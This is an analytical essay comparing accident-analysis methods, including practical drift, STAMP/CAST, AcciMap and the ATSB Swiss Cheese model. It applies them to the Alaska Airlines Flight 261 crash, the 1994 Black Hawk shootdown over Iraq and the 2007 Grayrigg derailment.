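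The accident aircraft had its last end play check in September 1997. The first reading was 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed, and the mechanic and inspector planned to replace the nut. The inspector later said he had wondered how soon the nut would exceed the limit, with two years to go before the next check. Three days later, the lead mechanic on another shift cancelled the replacement because the reading was within the limit, and ordered a recheck. Five new measurements gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

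### How well drift fits the record

Dekker's main claim is right. The greasing interval grew about fivefold between 1987 and 1996, and no single change looked reckless. But the increase was less gradual than he describes. He says the interval went from 700 hours to 1,000 in 1987, whereas the NTSB found that Alaska shortened it to 500 hours that year and then doubled it to 1,000 in 1988. That doubling was the largest proportional increase, and by the calculation above it cut the number of greasings that mechanics could safely miss from four to one. Dekker also starts from the 300 to 350 hours that Douglas specified for the DC-9 in the 1960s, while Alaska's records for the MD-80 begin at 700 hours. Part of the gap between the fivefold and eightfold increases in the two accounts therefore comes from combining a manufacturer's figure with an airline's.

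His claim that every step made local sense is harder to support. Alaska had some justification on file for the 1996 changes, but investigators could not establish what justification it had offered for those of 1988, 1991 and 1994. During those years the manufacturer still recommended greasing every 600 to 900 hours. In September 1991 it sent airlines a letter repeating the 600-hour figure, and Alaska's maintenance department received it. The airline was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600. Alaska may have had a sensible reason, but without a record of it, calling these steps "locally rational" is an assumption.

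Dekker writes that nobody broke any rules. That may be true of the intervals, which the FAA accepted, but Alaska changed its grease without the internal approvals its own procedures required, and mechanics failed to grease the screw properly. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour. Boeing, which had taken over the design by then, estimated about four and a half person-hours. His shortcut resembles what the organisational theorist Scott Snook called "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. But calling it drift would require evidence that mechanics had once spent longer on the job, and one mechanic's account of his own method doesn't show that.

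Some evidence suggests that the airline was under the economic pressure Rasmussen describes. Notes from the September 1997 maintenance visit include "continue parts ordering (PANIC)" and a warning that Tuesday's departure looked doubtful. NTSB member John Goglia wrote in a separate statement that rapid growth and the pursuit of profit had put increasing strain on the airline's maintenance. His claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that cost was the reason for any particular change in the table.

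In October 1998 the FAA introduced a new oversight system that left inspectors much less time to visit airlines. The inspector formerly responsible for Alaska's maintenance testified that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". The new system may explain why nobody noticed the poor greasing in 1999, but it can't explain how the intervals became so long, because Alaska had already made its last interval change before the system was introduced.

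### Objections to drift

Critics of drift-based models say that drift becomes visible only in hindsight. An investigator who knows that the screw failed can pick out the decisions that led there and ignore the many others that did not. Dekker warns against hindsight, so this is a serious difficulty for his model. In this case, some of the drift was visible beforehand. Anyone at Alaska could have graphed the greasing intervals in 1996 and compared them with the 1991 letter. The graph would have been a reason to look more closely, but nobody could have predicted the crash from it, because it could not have shown that mechanics would miss the greasings or that the nut on one aircraft would wear 12 times as fast as expected.

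A second difficulty is that organisations also drift without having accidents. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that US Airways greased its MD-80s every 2,500 hours, almost exactly as often as Alaska. Inspections after the crash found reportable problems on six of Alaska's 34 aircraft and none of US Airways' 62. Another airline in the NTSB's survey waited longer than Alaska between end play checks, about 10,500 hours. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Erik Hollnagel's view that gradual change is "normally a drift to success", as people learn to cope with conditions that the rule-makers did not foresee.

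The reply is that losing a margin makes an accident more likely without making it certain. US Airways may have had the same small tolerance for missed greasings but not missed any. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* blamed inadequate greasing combined with Alaska's long interval between end play checks. Boeing had an interest in this explanation, since its own guidance set a longer greasing interval than Alaska's, but the US Airways figures are consistent with it. A drift-based account is therefore incomplete until it identifies what turned a thin margin into a failure. It should also include comparisons with organisations that made the same changes and had no accident, because otherwise crashes are counted as evidence for drift without safe records ever being counted against it.

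*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) objects that the idea presupposes a correct way of working, from which people then depart. In the case of Flight 261, the size of the departure depends on the starting point chosen. Alaska's final greasing interval was more than seven times the 300 to 350 hours of the 1960s and about three to four times the 600 to 900 hours that followed, but it was careful by the standard of the 3,600 hours recommended in 1996. The oldest figure is not necessarily the right one, because designers of a new aircraft may be cautious for lack of experience. Returning to the original schedule would not always have been enough, either. The NTSB considered the manufacturer's recommended end play checks, every 7,000 or 7,200 hours, too far apart.

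The drift explanation can still hold despite this objection if the analyst measures movement towards a physical limit instead of away from an old rule. The nut's threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inches of wear, regardless of any written recommendation. The comparable limit for the greasing interval is how long the grease keeps protecting the nut, which nobody had established when the intervals grew.

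The most practical complaint about "drift" is that it doesn't identify a particular control to repair. An airline told to resist commercial pressure still doesn't know what to change. The NTSB reached more specific recommendations by asking who could change an interval and what evidence they needed. It wanted airlines to submit technical data for each task before lengthening its interval, and to obtain written approval from the inspector and agreement from the FAA office that certifies aircraft. It also wanted an inspector to sign off every greasing of the jackscrew. A control-based analyst would probably have looked for these controls first. The idea of drift does lead naturally to another of the NTSB's recommendations, that the FAA review all existing intervals for critical parts and find those that had been lengthened without engineering justification. An investigator concerned only with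 the failed part would have had less reason to ask for that review.

### Measuring the margin

A measured margin would answer several of these objections, because people could check it before an accident. For the jackscrew, one useful measure is the number of chances to find a worn nut before it becomes dangerous. If the nut on Flight 261 had worn steadily from 0.033 inches at 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours, it would have reached 0.093 inches after about 5,000 hours. Alaska's 9,550-hour interval allowed no check in that time, while the 5,000-hour interval of 1985 would have allowed one, at the very end. The NTSB noted that standard practice for cracks in aircraft structures is to allow at least two inspections before failure, which here would mean a check at least every 2,500 hours.

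Measurement errors reduce the margin further. The NTSB found that end play readings could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches in either direction. After 2,000 hours of steady wear, the true end play would have been 0.057 inches, but mechanics might have read 0.027 and passed the part. After 4,000 hours it would have been 0.081 inches, and even the lowest likely reading, 0.051, would have failed. These figures assume constant wear and a correct starting value, neither of which the NTSB could confirm. They still show why one check before failure is not enough, whichever of the old schedules was correct.

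The same approach would have made the readings of September 1997 more informative. A new jackscrew has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play. At the expected rate of wear, this one should have had 0.021 to 0.028 inches after its 17,699 hours of flying. The two readings, 0.033 and 0.040 inches, were higher than that, although both passed. The test was so inaccurate that neither reading proves the nut was wearing too fast. A series of readings would have been better evidence, but the manufacturer did not require airlines to record results within the limit, so the earlier checks in 1993 and 1995 were little help. The NTSB later recommended that airlines permanently track the readings and wear rate of every jackscrew.

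Other records already contained some of the warning signs. Of 214 jackscrews that Boeing's contractor received for overhaul between 1996 and 1999, 13 had at least 0.045 inches of end play. One from a Delta Air Lines aircraft had 0.075 inches, nearly twice the limit, and Delta's mechanics had found it during a routine check in July 1999. Each airline that sent in a worn part could regard it as a successful repair. Anyone who combined the results could have seen that nuts were regularly wearing past the limit before they were removed.

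After the crash, the FAA required greasing every 650 hours and end play checks every 2,000. The NTSB also wanted a design that would keep the aircraft controllable even if the threads failed completely. Goglia supported this with reservations, because he feared that airlines would take less care of a mechanism they believed to be fail-safe. Rasmussen's model gives his concern some support. A safer design moves the boundary of acceptable performance further away, but the pressure to save time and money remains and may gradually use up the new margin.

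## The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994: drift and control explanations of one accident

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, the pilots were experienced, and a radar aircraft was controlling traffic in the area. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a General Accounting Office report requested by members of Congress, reviewed the military's investigations. Scott Snook developed his theory of practical drift to explain the accident, and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) analyzes it in a chapter that demonstrates STAMP. Leveson drew on Snook's book as well as the official reports, so differences between their explanations come more often from the models than from the evidence.

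### The events of 14 April

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies set up Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurdish refugees. Fighters from Incirlik in Turkey patrolled a no-fly zone over Iraq north of the 36th parallel. Army helicopters from another Turkish base, Diyarbakir, carried people and supplies, usually to Zakhu, a small town just inside the zone. An AWACS, a converted Boeing 707 with a large radar dome, acted as a flying control tower. One controller on board handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it.

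The two Black Hawks entered the zone at about 09:21, reported to the en route controller and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone, with senior officers on board. The pilots gave the en route controller their destination by its code name, "Lima". When they flew among the mountains, the AWACS lost their signals, and the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from its screens.

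The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters first entered the zone. They were to search it for Iraqi aircraft before any other coalition aircraft flew in. Two minutes after they entered, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. He reported it, and a controller on the AWACS replied "clean there", meaning he had no radar contact at that spot. The pilot also sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. He got no answer in one mode, and in another he got the right answer for a second and then nothing for four or five seconds. He called the AWACS again, and this time the en route controller said "hits there", without adding that the aircraft might be friendly.

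The lead pilot then flew past the two helicopters for a look, at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above them. He identified them as Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman radioed "tally two", which the leader took as confirmation, although the wingman later testified that he had only meant he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired at one of them, about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

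### Practical drift

Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) argued that local practice slowly separates from written procedure because the two serve different needs. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes rules as global and static, and tasks as local and changing. People find that they cannot do the job if they follow every rule, so they work out shortcuts that suit their own part of it. Rasmussen's model describes an organisation moving towards a boundary, whereas Snook was more interested in how units grow apart as each adapts sensibly to its own work.

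He described four stages. In the first, which he called "designed", planners write rules for an operation in which any unit might affect any other. Under Provide Comfort's rules, nobody was to enter the zone until fighters had searched it. Fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. Aircraft used one identification code and radio frequency on the way to the zone and different ones inside it. A pilot who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to tell the air commander's representative aboard the AWACS, so that somebody could check before anyone fired.

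When the units put the rules into practice in the second stage, "engineered", the rules seem excessive because the units seldom affect one another. Provide Comfort's fighters and helicopters flew from different bases at different heights, and the helicopters rarely went far past the border. In September 1991 the operation gained aircraft and lost most of its ground troops, but the accident investigators found no evidence that anyone had updated the operations plan.

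In the third stage, "applied", people follow the practice that works for them and take the absence of accidents as confirmation. The AWACS crews kept helicopters under the en route controller even inside the zone, because passing them to another controller and back for a short visit to Zakhu seemed a waste of effort. The helicopter pilots entered the zone before the fighters had searched it and kept their en route code and frequency. F-15 pilots learned simplified rules of engagement. The operation ran for about three years without an accident.

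In the last stage, "failed", circumstances suddenly make the units depend on one another. Each follows its own practice while assuming that the others follow the written rules. On 14 April the Black Hawks were deep in the zone when the fighters came to search it. The F-15 pilots relied on the rule that no friendly aircraft could be there ahead of them, and the helicopter pilots relied on the AWACS to track them.

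The evidence is very good for the fourth stage but weaker for the third, because some of the departures from the rules were deliberate decisions. Leveson reports that the helicopters had an official exemption from the rule about waiting for the fighters. The operation's commander testified that staff had presented the helicopters' use of the en route frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer radios. The simplified rules of engagement and the handling of helicopters by AWACS crews are better candidates for drift, but nobody seems to have dated either change, whereas the maintenance records at Alaska Airlines gave the interval before and after each step. Investigators of the shootdown documented the gap between the units in detail, but its gradual growth is largely an inference.

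### STAMP's account of control

STAMP combines the ideas of a safety constraint, a control structure and a process model. Leveson draws on control theory, in which any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a process model. In STAMP, the goal is the safety constraint the controller has to enforce. The process model describes what state the process is in and how that state can change. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, while a refinery manager's has to include the condition of the safety equipment and the training of the staff.

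A controller can do its job properly and still cause an accident if its model is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that its doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. Software on the Mars Polar Lander registered a landing too early and shut down the descent engines.

Leveson distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Each has an example over Iraq:

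1. The controller gives an unsafe command. The lead F-15 pilot cleared his wingman to shoot.
2. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. Nobody on the AWACS warned the fighters about the helicopters.
3. The controller gives the right command too early or too late. The F-15 pilots acted so fast that an order to hold fire would probably have come too late.
4. The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. The en route controller removed the helicopters' symbol from the screen while they were still flying in the zone.

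An accident can also happen when someone doesn't follow a correct command, as when a pilot skips a step in the rules of engagement.

To explain an unsafe action, the analyst checks each part of the control loop. The controller may have received wrong instructions from a higher level, or its procedure may no longer suit the process. Leveson calls this procedure a control algorithm, whether a computer or a person follows it. The controller's process model may be wrong, often because feedback is missing, late or misleading. At Three Mile Island, operators read an indicator as showing that a valve had moved, when it showed only that power had reached the valve. The equipment or people receiving the command may fail to carry it out, or something outside may disturb the process.

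The remaining cause is poor coordination between controllers, which is most likely where their responsibilities meet or overlap. Before the loss of a Milstar satellite, every group testing the launch software thought another group had tested it with the actual flight data. No group had, and the data contained a typing error. Leveson also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where departments worked together, although these areas made up a small part of the industry's activity.

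### From the aircraft to the European command

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, starts with the aircraft and moves upwards. At the lowest level, the constraint was that nobody must fire at friendly aircraft. Almost all the equipment worked as its designers intended, but much of it did not work together. The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies. A shared frequency would not have helped, because the F-15s were using jam-resistant radios whose signals the helicopters could not receive. The F-15 pilots could have switched to a mode without jam resistance, but their list of aircraft types for which they had to do so left out Black Hawks.

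The identification equipment is the only component that may have failed. The helicopters were transmitting the code for aircraft outside the zone, and the accident board blamed this for the missing reply in the first mode. An Air Force task force disagreed, concluding that the F-15s should have received a reply whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters at the time. Nobody has fully explained the difference, even after tests with the same fighters.

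The F-15 pilots had to know which aircraft were in the zone and follow the rules of engagement before firing. Their process model was wrong because they believed that no friendly helicopters were there and had a poor idea of what a Black Hawk looked like from a fighter. The Army had supplied training photographs that were all taken from the ground, and none showed the large extra fuel tanks that made these helicopters look more like Hinds. The lead pilot's pass gave him little feedback to correct his mistake. When the accident board had other pilots repeat the pass, they could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one. The wingman's "tally two" was ambiguous, and the leader did not ask what he meant.

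The helicopter pilots had a faulty model too, because they did not know the zone had its own identification code. According to Leveson and colleagues, helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopter pilots got new radios after the accident.

The constraint on the controllers aboard the AWACS was to keep track of every aircraft and prevent a pilot from mistaking a friendly one for an enemy. The en route controller thought the Black Hawks were still near the border. He did not know which town "Lima" was and did not look it up. After the accident he found the list of code names at the back of the aircraft, in the surveillance section. Other crew members assumed that the helicopters had landed, because their signals had faded. The surveillance officer had put a flashing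 arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

The air commander's representative on board had the authority to stop the attack and expected pilots to consult him about any unidentified aircraft. The F-15 pilots did not, so he lacked the feedback he needed. The surveillance staff said they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, but the other controllers thought surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere. It was the crew's first day working together, and they had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Experienced instructors were on board to help them, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and sleep.

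The joint command, which oversaw both the Army and Air Force parts of the operation, had to give everyone compatible procedures and equipment and check that the procedures still worked. Its commander believed they did. He often flew on the Black Hawks as a passenger and had the impression that the AWACS was tracking them. He was also an active F-16 pilot, and he saw the helicopters' flight times at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. But the leader of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron never flew that low, and its leader had not asked for it. The joint command lacked formal feedback, such as an audit, that would have covered the squadrons the commander did not fly with. The post for coordinating the two services had disappeared in the 1991 reorganisation, and no helicopter representative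 had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

The European command was supposed to review the operation's plans and supply the people it needed. Missing feedback was less of a problem at this level, because the joint commander had asked several times for an F-15 pilot on his staff. The commander of the 17th Air Force told him that none could be spared, and the staff got one only after the accident. Leveson and colleagues give this level a single paragraph and name no faulty process model in it.

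### Finding unsafe control in advance

Leveson describes hazard analysis as investigating an accident before it happens. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP this way, while a companion method, CAST, applies it to accidents that have already occurred. An STPA analyst first decides which losses and hazards matter, then draws the control structure. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways, then looks around the control loop for possible causes.

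Suppose a planner for Provide Comfort had considered one control action, in which the AWACS tells fighters where friendly aircraft are. The fighters could attack a friendly aircraft by mistake if the AWACS gave no warning, gave the wrong position, gave it after the pilots had fired, or stopped giving updates while a helicopter was still in the zone. To find causes for the last of these, the planner would ask how a controller knows that a helicopter has left. If controllers rely on its signal fading, they could conclude that it has left when it has only flown behind a mountain. The constraint would then be that controllers keep a helicopter on the screen until its crew has reported landing or leaving.

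The example relies on hindsight because it starts with the control action that mattered. A real planner would have had to examine dozens of others and repeat the work when the mission changed in September 1991.

### What each explanation adds

The table compares practical drift and STAMP on six findings. The pairing is an interpretation of the two approaches and does not come from a published comparison.

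| Finding | As practical drift | As inadequate control |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopters entered before the fighters' search | A strict rule did not suit daily trips to Zakhu | Command granted an exemption and did not tell the F-15 pilots |
| The en route controller kept the helicopters inside the zone | A shortcut saved effort on brief visits | No written procedure covered helicopters, and nobody checked the habit |
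| The F-15s and helicopters could not talk | Separate working lives hid the problem | The services' radios developed at different speeds, and the list of exceptions left out Black Hawks |
| The lead pilot fired within minutes | Expectation, training and rivalry encouraged a quick attack | His process model was wrong, and he bypassed the officer who could stop him |
| The AWACS crew gave no warning | Crew members relied on one another to watch | Responsibilities overlapped, and the helicopters' signals had faded |
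| The joint commander thought coordination was working | One squadron's private solution hid the gap from him | He had informal feedback from part of the operation and no audit of the rest |

STAMP explains the first finding better, because the exemption was official and the danger was that nobody told the fighter pilots about it. STAMP also explains the radio problem better. An observer could have watched each unit's habits for months without learning that the units' radios were incompatible, but an analyst who draws a communication channel has to ask whether it works.

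Leveson and colleagues describe only one factual dispute with Snook, and it concerns the second finding. Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side, though they concede that controllers sitting together might have talked about the traffic. If they are right about the normal practice, the terminal mattered little, and the routine omission of the handover is a better example of practical drift than the equipment failure Snook blamed.

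STAMP can accommodate drift because Leveson treats a control structure as continually adapting. She borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without the matching change in another. The radios and the lost coordinating post are both examples. Pacemakers are a simpler one. Their designers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to implant them in children. Leveson's remedy is to record such assumptions and have somebody monitor whether they still hold. For the AWACS crews, that would have meant checking whether it was still safe to leave helicopters flying to Irbil with the en route controller.

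STAMP is less helpful in explaining people's motives. Leveson records that fighter pilots kept radio talk to a minimum, which discouraged questions. She also notes that F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous shootdown and all those in Bosnia, and that F-16s were due in the zone soon after the F-15s. But she lists these facts beside the control loop, under "context", without explaining how they affect what the controller does, and writes that classifying such influences would be premature.

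In Snook's account, pilots rarely had a chance of combat in peacetime, and their training had made fast defensive reactions almost automatic. Their expectations influenced what they heard, so an ambiguous "tally two" sounded like agreement. This helps explain why a pilot with time to spare did not use it. The helicopters were slow and were flying away from the Kurdish security zone, and officials later testified that there had been no need to hurry.

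Claims about motives are hard to check, however. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their accounts changed between the day of the shootdown and the investigation a week later. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on the tape that would have recorded his view. STAMP analysts have a similar problem when they describe a person's process model, because they also infer beliefs from behaviour and testimony. Their inference is better supported for the AWACS controller, who had a specific gap in his knowledge because he had failed to look up "Lima".

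### Other methods, same accident

Neville Stanton and his colleagues have used the shootdown to try out EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which combines several methods for mapping tasks, communications and knowledge in a team. Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, divided the event into 11 phases and charted who knew what in each. They found that the F-15 pilots knew a Black Hawk might fly that day, but that almost everything else they learned suggested none was in the zone yet. This included the entry rule, the flight schedule, the briefing, the AWACS's "clean there" and the missing electronic reply. By the time the lead pilot looked at the helicopters, he would have needed strong evidence to change his mind.

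A STAMP analyst can report that the pilots' process model was wrong, and Snook can say that they saw what they expected. The sequence from Rafferty and colleagues also shows when that expectation formed and which messages strengthened it, so a planner could decide where to insert a correction.

Their numbers are less convincing. They rated coordination during the event at 1.93 out of 3 and suggested that poor coordination might have been a cause. But they had no comparable score for a day when the fighters searched the zone safely, so there is no way to tell whether 1.93 is unusual. The seven aspects they rated, from leadership to decision-making, all scored between 1.90 and 1.96, so the scores give little indication of which one needed attention.

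In *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012) applied four methods to the shootdown: EAST, STAMP, HFACS and AcciMap (Rasmussen's method of charting decisions from government down to equipment). They judged each against 11 criteria and concluded that EAST appeared to perform best. Stanton helped to develop EAST, and he and Rafferty had already used it on this accident, so they knew it well and had reasons to favour it. Their result is a judgement about how useful the methods are, and it does not show that an EAST analysis would have led to better recommendations.

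The choice of evidence can also affect a comparison. Ladkin and Stuphorn's *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* uses another method, Why-Because Analysis, and starts from the executive summary of the official report. Leveson used the full report, the congressional auditors' review and two books. If her analysis contains more causes than theirs, some of the difference may come from her additional sources rather than from STAMP.

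### How much work, and where to stop

One objection to STAMP is that it takes too much effort. Leveson's chapter on this single accident is more than 60 pages long, and she and her colleagues had to leave much of the analysis out of their conference paper. She had unusually good material, because the controversy had produced books and a second official review. She says the original accident report omitted important causes, and an investigator without those extra sources would have had to find the missing information through interviews.

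Leveson replies that in her group's experience the STAMP methods are "more effective, less expensive, and easier to use" than existing ones. This is her opinion of methods she developed, and the shootdown chapter gives no hours or costs to support it. Her second, more practical reply is that an analyst can concentrate on the parts of the structure that bear on one hazard and treat the rest as inputs. For a safety officer who wanted to prevent another friendly-fire accident in the zone, the AWACS and the joint command would have been a manageable start.

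That answer leads to the other objection, that someone has to choose where the system ends. Leveson's rule is to identify the hazard first and then work down from the whole system to its parts. Here that clearly includes the AWACS, the two services' headquarters and the people who wrote the flight orders. It is less clear whether the rule includes the people above them. Leveson and colleagues mention that shrinking defence budgets and a growing number of missions had left AWACS crews overworked and poorly trained. They treat this as context, although Congress and the Pentagon set those budgets and could be modelled as controllers.

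The analysis traces the failure to communicate by radio to the Army and Air Force updating their equipment at different rates, but it concentrates on operations, and its control structure has no level for the offices that bought the radios. That scope is enough for a commander who needs to rewrite the flight orders. Someone trying to stop the services from buying incompatible radios would have to add procurement to the control structure and then find out what the buyers knew about each other's plans.

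## The Grayrigg derailment, 2007: one report analysed by three methods

In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) applied AcciMap, STAMP and a version of the Swiss Cheese Model to a single official report on the derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England. They wanted to know whether the Swiss Cheese Model could still handle the analysis that its critics say needs a newer model. Using one report avoided part of the problem with studies of the Black Hawk shootdown, where differences in source material complicated some comparisons of methods.

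### How the points failed

At 20:12 on 23 February 2007, an express from London to Glasgow ran at 95 mph onto a set of points, which are movable rails that divert trains from one track to another. All nine vehicles derailed, and eight fell down an embankment. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) ruled out the driving, the condition of the train and the weather. Its report, *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008), traces the accident to the points, which had been coming apart for at least 11 days.

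A set of points has two movable switch rails between two fixed stock rails. One switch rail lies closed against its stock rail while the other stands open, leaving room for the wheels to pass. Stretcher bars tie the two switch rails together. The points involved in the derailment had four stretcher bars, one of which was part of the locking mechanism.

The failures began with the third of those other bars. On 7 January a patroller reported that the nuts holding it to the right-hand switch rail had come off. A repair team fitted replacements and tightened them with adjustable spanners, as the rules allowed. Since April 2006 the rules had also required an investigation when such a joint failed, but nobody had briefed the local staff on this, and none took place. By 12 February the new fasteners had failed too and the bar had broken. RAIB could not establish exactly why, but its calculations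 indicated that the joint's design could not guarantee enough grip to withstand ordinary traffic.

A second fault made the broken bar more dangerous. The gap between the right-hand switch rail and its stock rail, on the closed side, was about 8 mm instead of 1.5 mm. This did little harm while the bar was intact, because each passing train pushed the right-hand rail shut and the bar moved the left-hand rail clear of the wheels. Once the joint had failed, the left-hand rail settled closer to its own stock rail, and the backs of passing wheels began to hit it. The second bar was missing by 21 February, and the remaining two failed within the next two days. The left-hand rail was then free to move, and the train's left-hand wheels passed on the wrong side of it.

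The third factor was a missed inspection. On Monday 12 February the local track section manager, who already had a supervisory inspection to do on Sunday 18 February, agreed to do the routine weekly inspection as well. The weekly inspection extended further north and included the points. By Sunday he had forgotten about the extra inspection, and he stopped before reaching the points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as done.

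RAIB concluded that all three factors were necessary. The missed inspection was necessary only if a patroller would have noticed a fault. Five weekly inspections between 14 January and 11 February had reported no defects, and loose nuts are hard to spot. But by 18 February a bar had broken, which a patroller could have found, so the conclusion is reasonable.

### Three ways to code a report

Underwood and Waterson worked from a 2011 edition of the official report. Whenever a passage matched one of a method's definitions, they labelled it and placed it on that method's diagram. Underwood did the Swiss Cheese and STAMP analyses, and Waterson did the AcciMap. Each then checked the other's work, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed.

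Underwood and Waterson used a version of Swiss Cheese from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which has used it in investigations since 2002. It sorts events and conditions that increase risk into five levels: occurrence events, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. The risk controls correspond to Reason's slices. The ATSB had replaced wording that suggested blame and changed the model to cover technical faults better. Underwood and Waterson added a sixth level for the regulator, as the ATSB has sometimes done.

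An AcciMap chart has six levels. From top to bottom, these are national government; regulators and associations; company management and local government; technical and operational management; physical processes and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst fills them with boxes for decisions, their consequences, and preconditions that need no further explanation, then draws an arrow wherever one of these influenced another. A reader can follow the arrows from a management decision down to a broken part. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *'Remixing Rasmussen'* that the levels reflect Rasmussen's view that decisions must travel down a system and information back up.

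Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung also designed companion charts. An ActorMap shows who made the decisions, and an InfoFlowMap shows how those people communicated. Together, the charts cover much of what a STAMP analyst puts into a control structure, but Underwood and Waterson did not draw them for Grayrigg.

For STAMP they used CAST, in a version with nine steps:

1. Identify the system and the hazard. They chose the UK railway, and a derailment caused by failed points.
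2. State the safety constraints. The parts of the points had to operate within their design limits, and maintenance had to correct any defect.
3. Document the control structure. It ran from the regulator, through the senior managers of Network Rail, which manages Britain's tracks, to the team that maintained the points.
4. Establish the events leading up to the loss. Their list began with an inspection on 1 December 2006.
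5. Analyse the loss at the physical level, which here meant rails, bars and bolts.
6. Analyse the higher levels. For each controller, they recorded its safety responsibilities, its unsafe decisions, the reasons for them and the context.
7. Examine coordination and communication. For example, nobody had trained the maintenance teams on the 1.5 mm gap.
8. Determine how the system and its control structure changed over time.
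9. Make recommendations. They left this step out, as beyond the scope of their study.

### The missed inspection in each output

On the ATSB chart, the manager's lapse is one box on the level for individual actions. Boxes beside it record that nobody noticed the missed inspection, rescheduled it or told the track maintenance engineer. The local conditions include short winter daylight, restricted access to the track, long working hours and a roster sheet that never reached the manager. The risk controls include the track access policy, the patrol procedures and the review meeting. On the level above, Network Rail's approach to maintenance management weakens many of these controls. The chart can therefore show a common cause, unlike BP's row of slices for the *Deepwater Horizon*.

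The AcciMap has nearly the same boxes in different places. The lapse is grouped with the physical processes and people's actions, on the same level as the failing bolts. The chart shows it as an indirect contribution, a missed chance to find the damage. The access policy appears as a decision by technical and operational managers. Underwood and Waterson thought the ATSB chart separated local events and conditions more clearly, while the AcciMap gave more detail about the levels of management.

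The STAMP analysis describes the manager in a page of text instead of a box. Underwood's doctoral thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap* (2013), reproduces it. The manager's responsibilities included checking that other people's track inspections were effective. His unsafe actions were forgetting to inspect the points and filing a report on a template whose northern limit lay 640 yards beyond where he had stopped. He forgot partly because the roster sheet that would normally have reminded him was missing, and partly because he had set out with two particular jobs in mind, to recheck a repair and to look at some badly worn rail. He usually worked 50 to 60 hours a week, and he had volunteered for the extra inspection to free two colleagues for overdue maintenance.

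The analysis then turns to his managers. Network Rail had not considered whether timetable changes would make it harder for inspectors to get onto the track. Its auditors did not check the condition of equipment or watch inspectors at work, and it no longer required independent inspections. The audits were unlikely to expose a false record because they did not compare the paperwork with the track.

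Someone reading either chart would probably start with track access, staffing and the review meeting. The STAMP pages would lead them more directly to ask how anyone above the manager could have learned that an inspection had been missed. This is an interpretation of the outputs, because the study made no recommendations.

### What the extra time bought

All three methods covered the whole system up to the regulator. The table summarises Underwood and Waterson's comparison. Their reliability ratings are judgements based mainly on the guidance available to analysts, not measurements of how well analysts agree.

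| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP, through CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the results | One chart | One chart | Several diagrams and pages of text |
| Structure of the system | Little information | Little information | Shown in a diagram |
| Safety goals of each component | Implied | Implied | Stated |
| Effect of missing feedback on managers | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | Stated |
| Context of managers' decisions | Not on the chart | Shown | Stated |
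| Time needed | Similar to AcciMap | Similar to the ATSB model | About twice as long |
| Reliability, as rated by the researchers | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

The two charts communicated the findings better because a reader could see the whole accident on one page. STAMP took longer because it had more steps and needed more information about the components. The researchers estimated that adding an ActorMap and an InfoFlowMap to the AcciMap would have taken about as long as STAMP. If they are right, the most time-consuming task under either method is working out who controlled whom and what each person knew. But they never drew the companion charts, and they reported only the ratio of times, not the hours.

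The extra time made the missing feedback easier to see, but RAIB had already found that Network Rail had no systematic overview of how individual components of its points were performing. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* includes a recommendation that the company collect and analyse data on warning signs in its points. The regulator considers this recommendation implemented.

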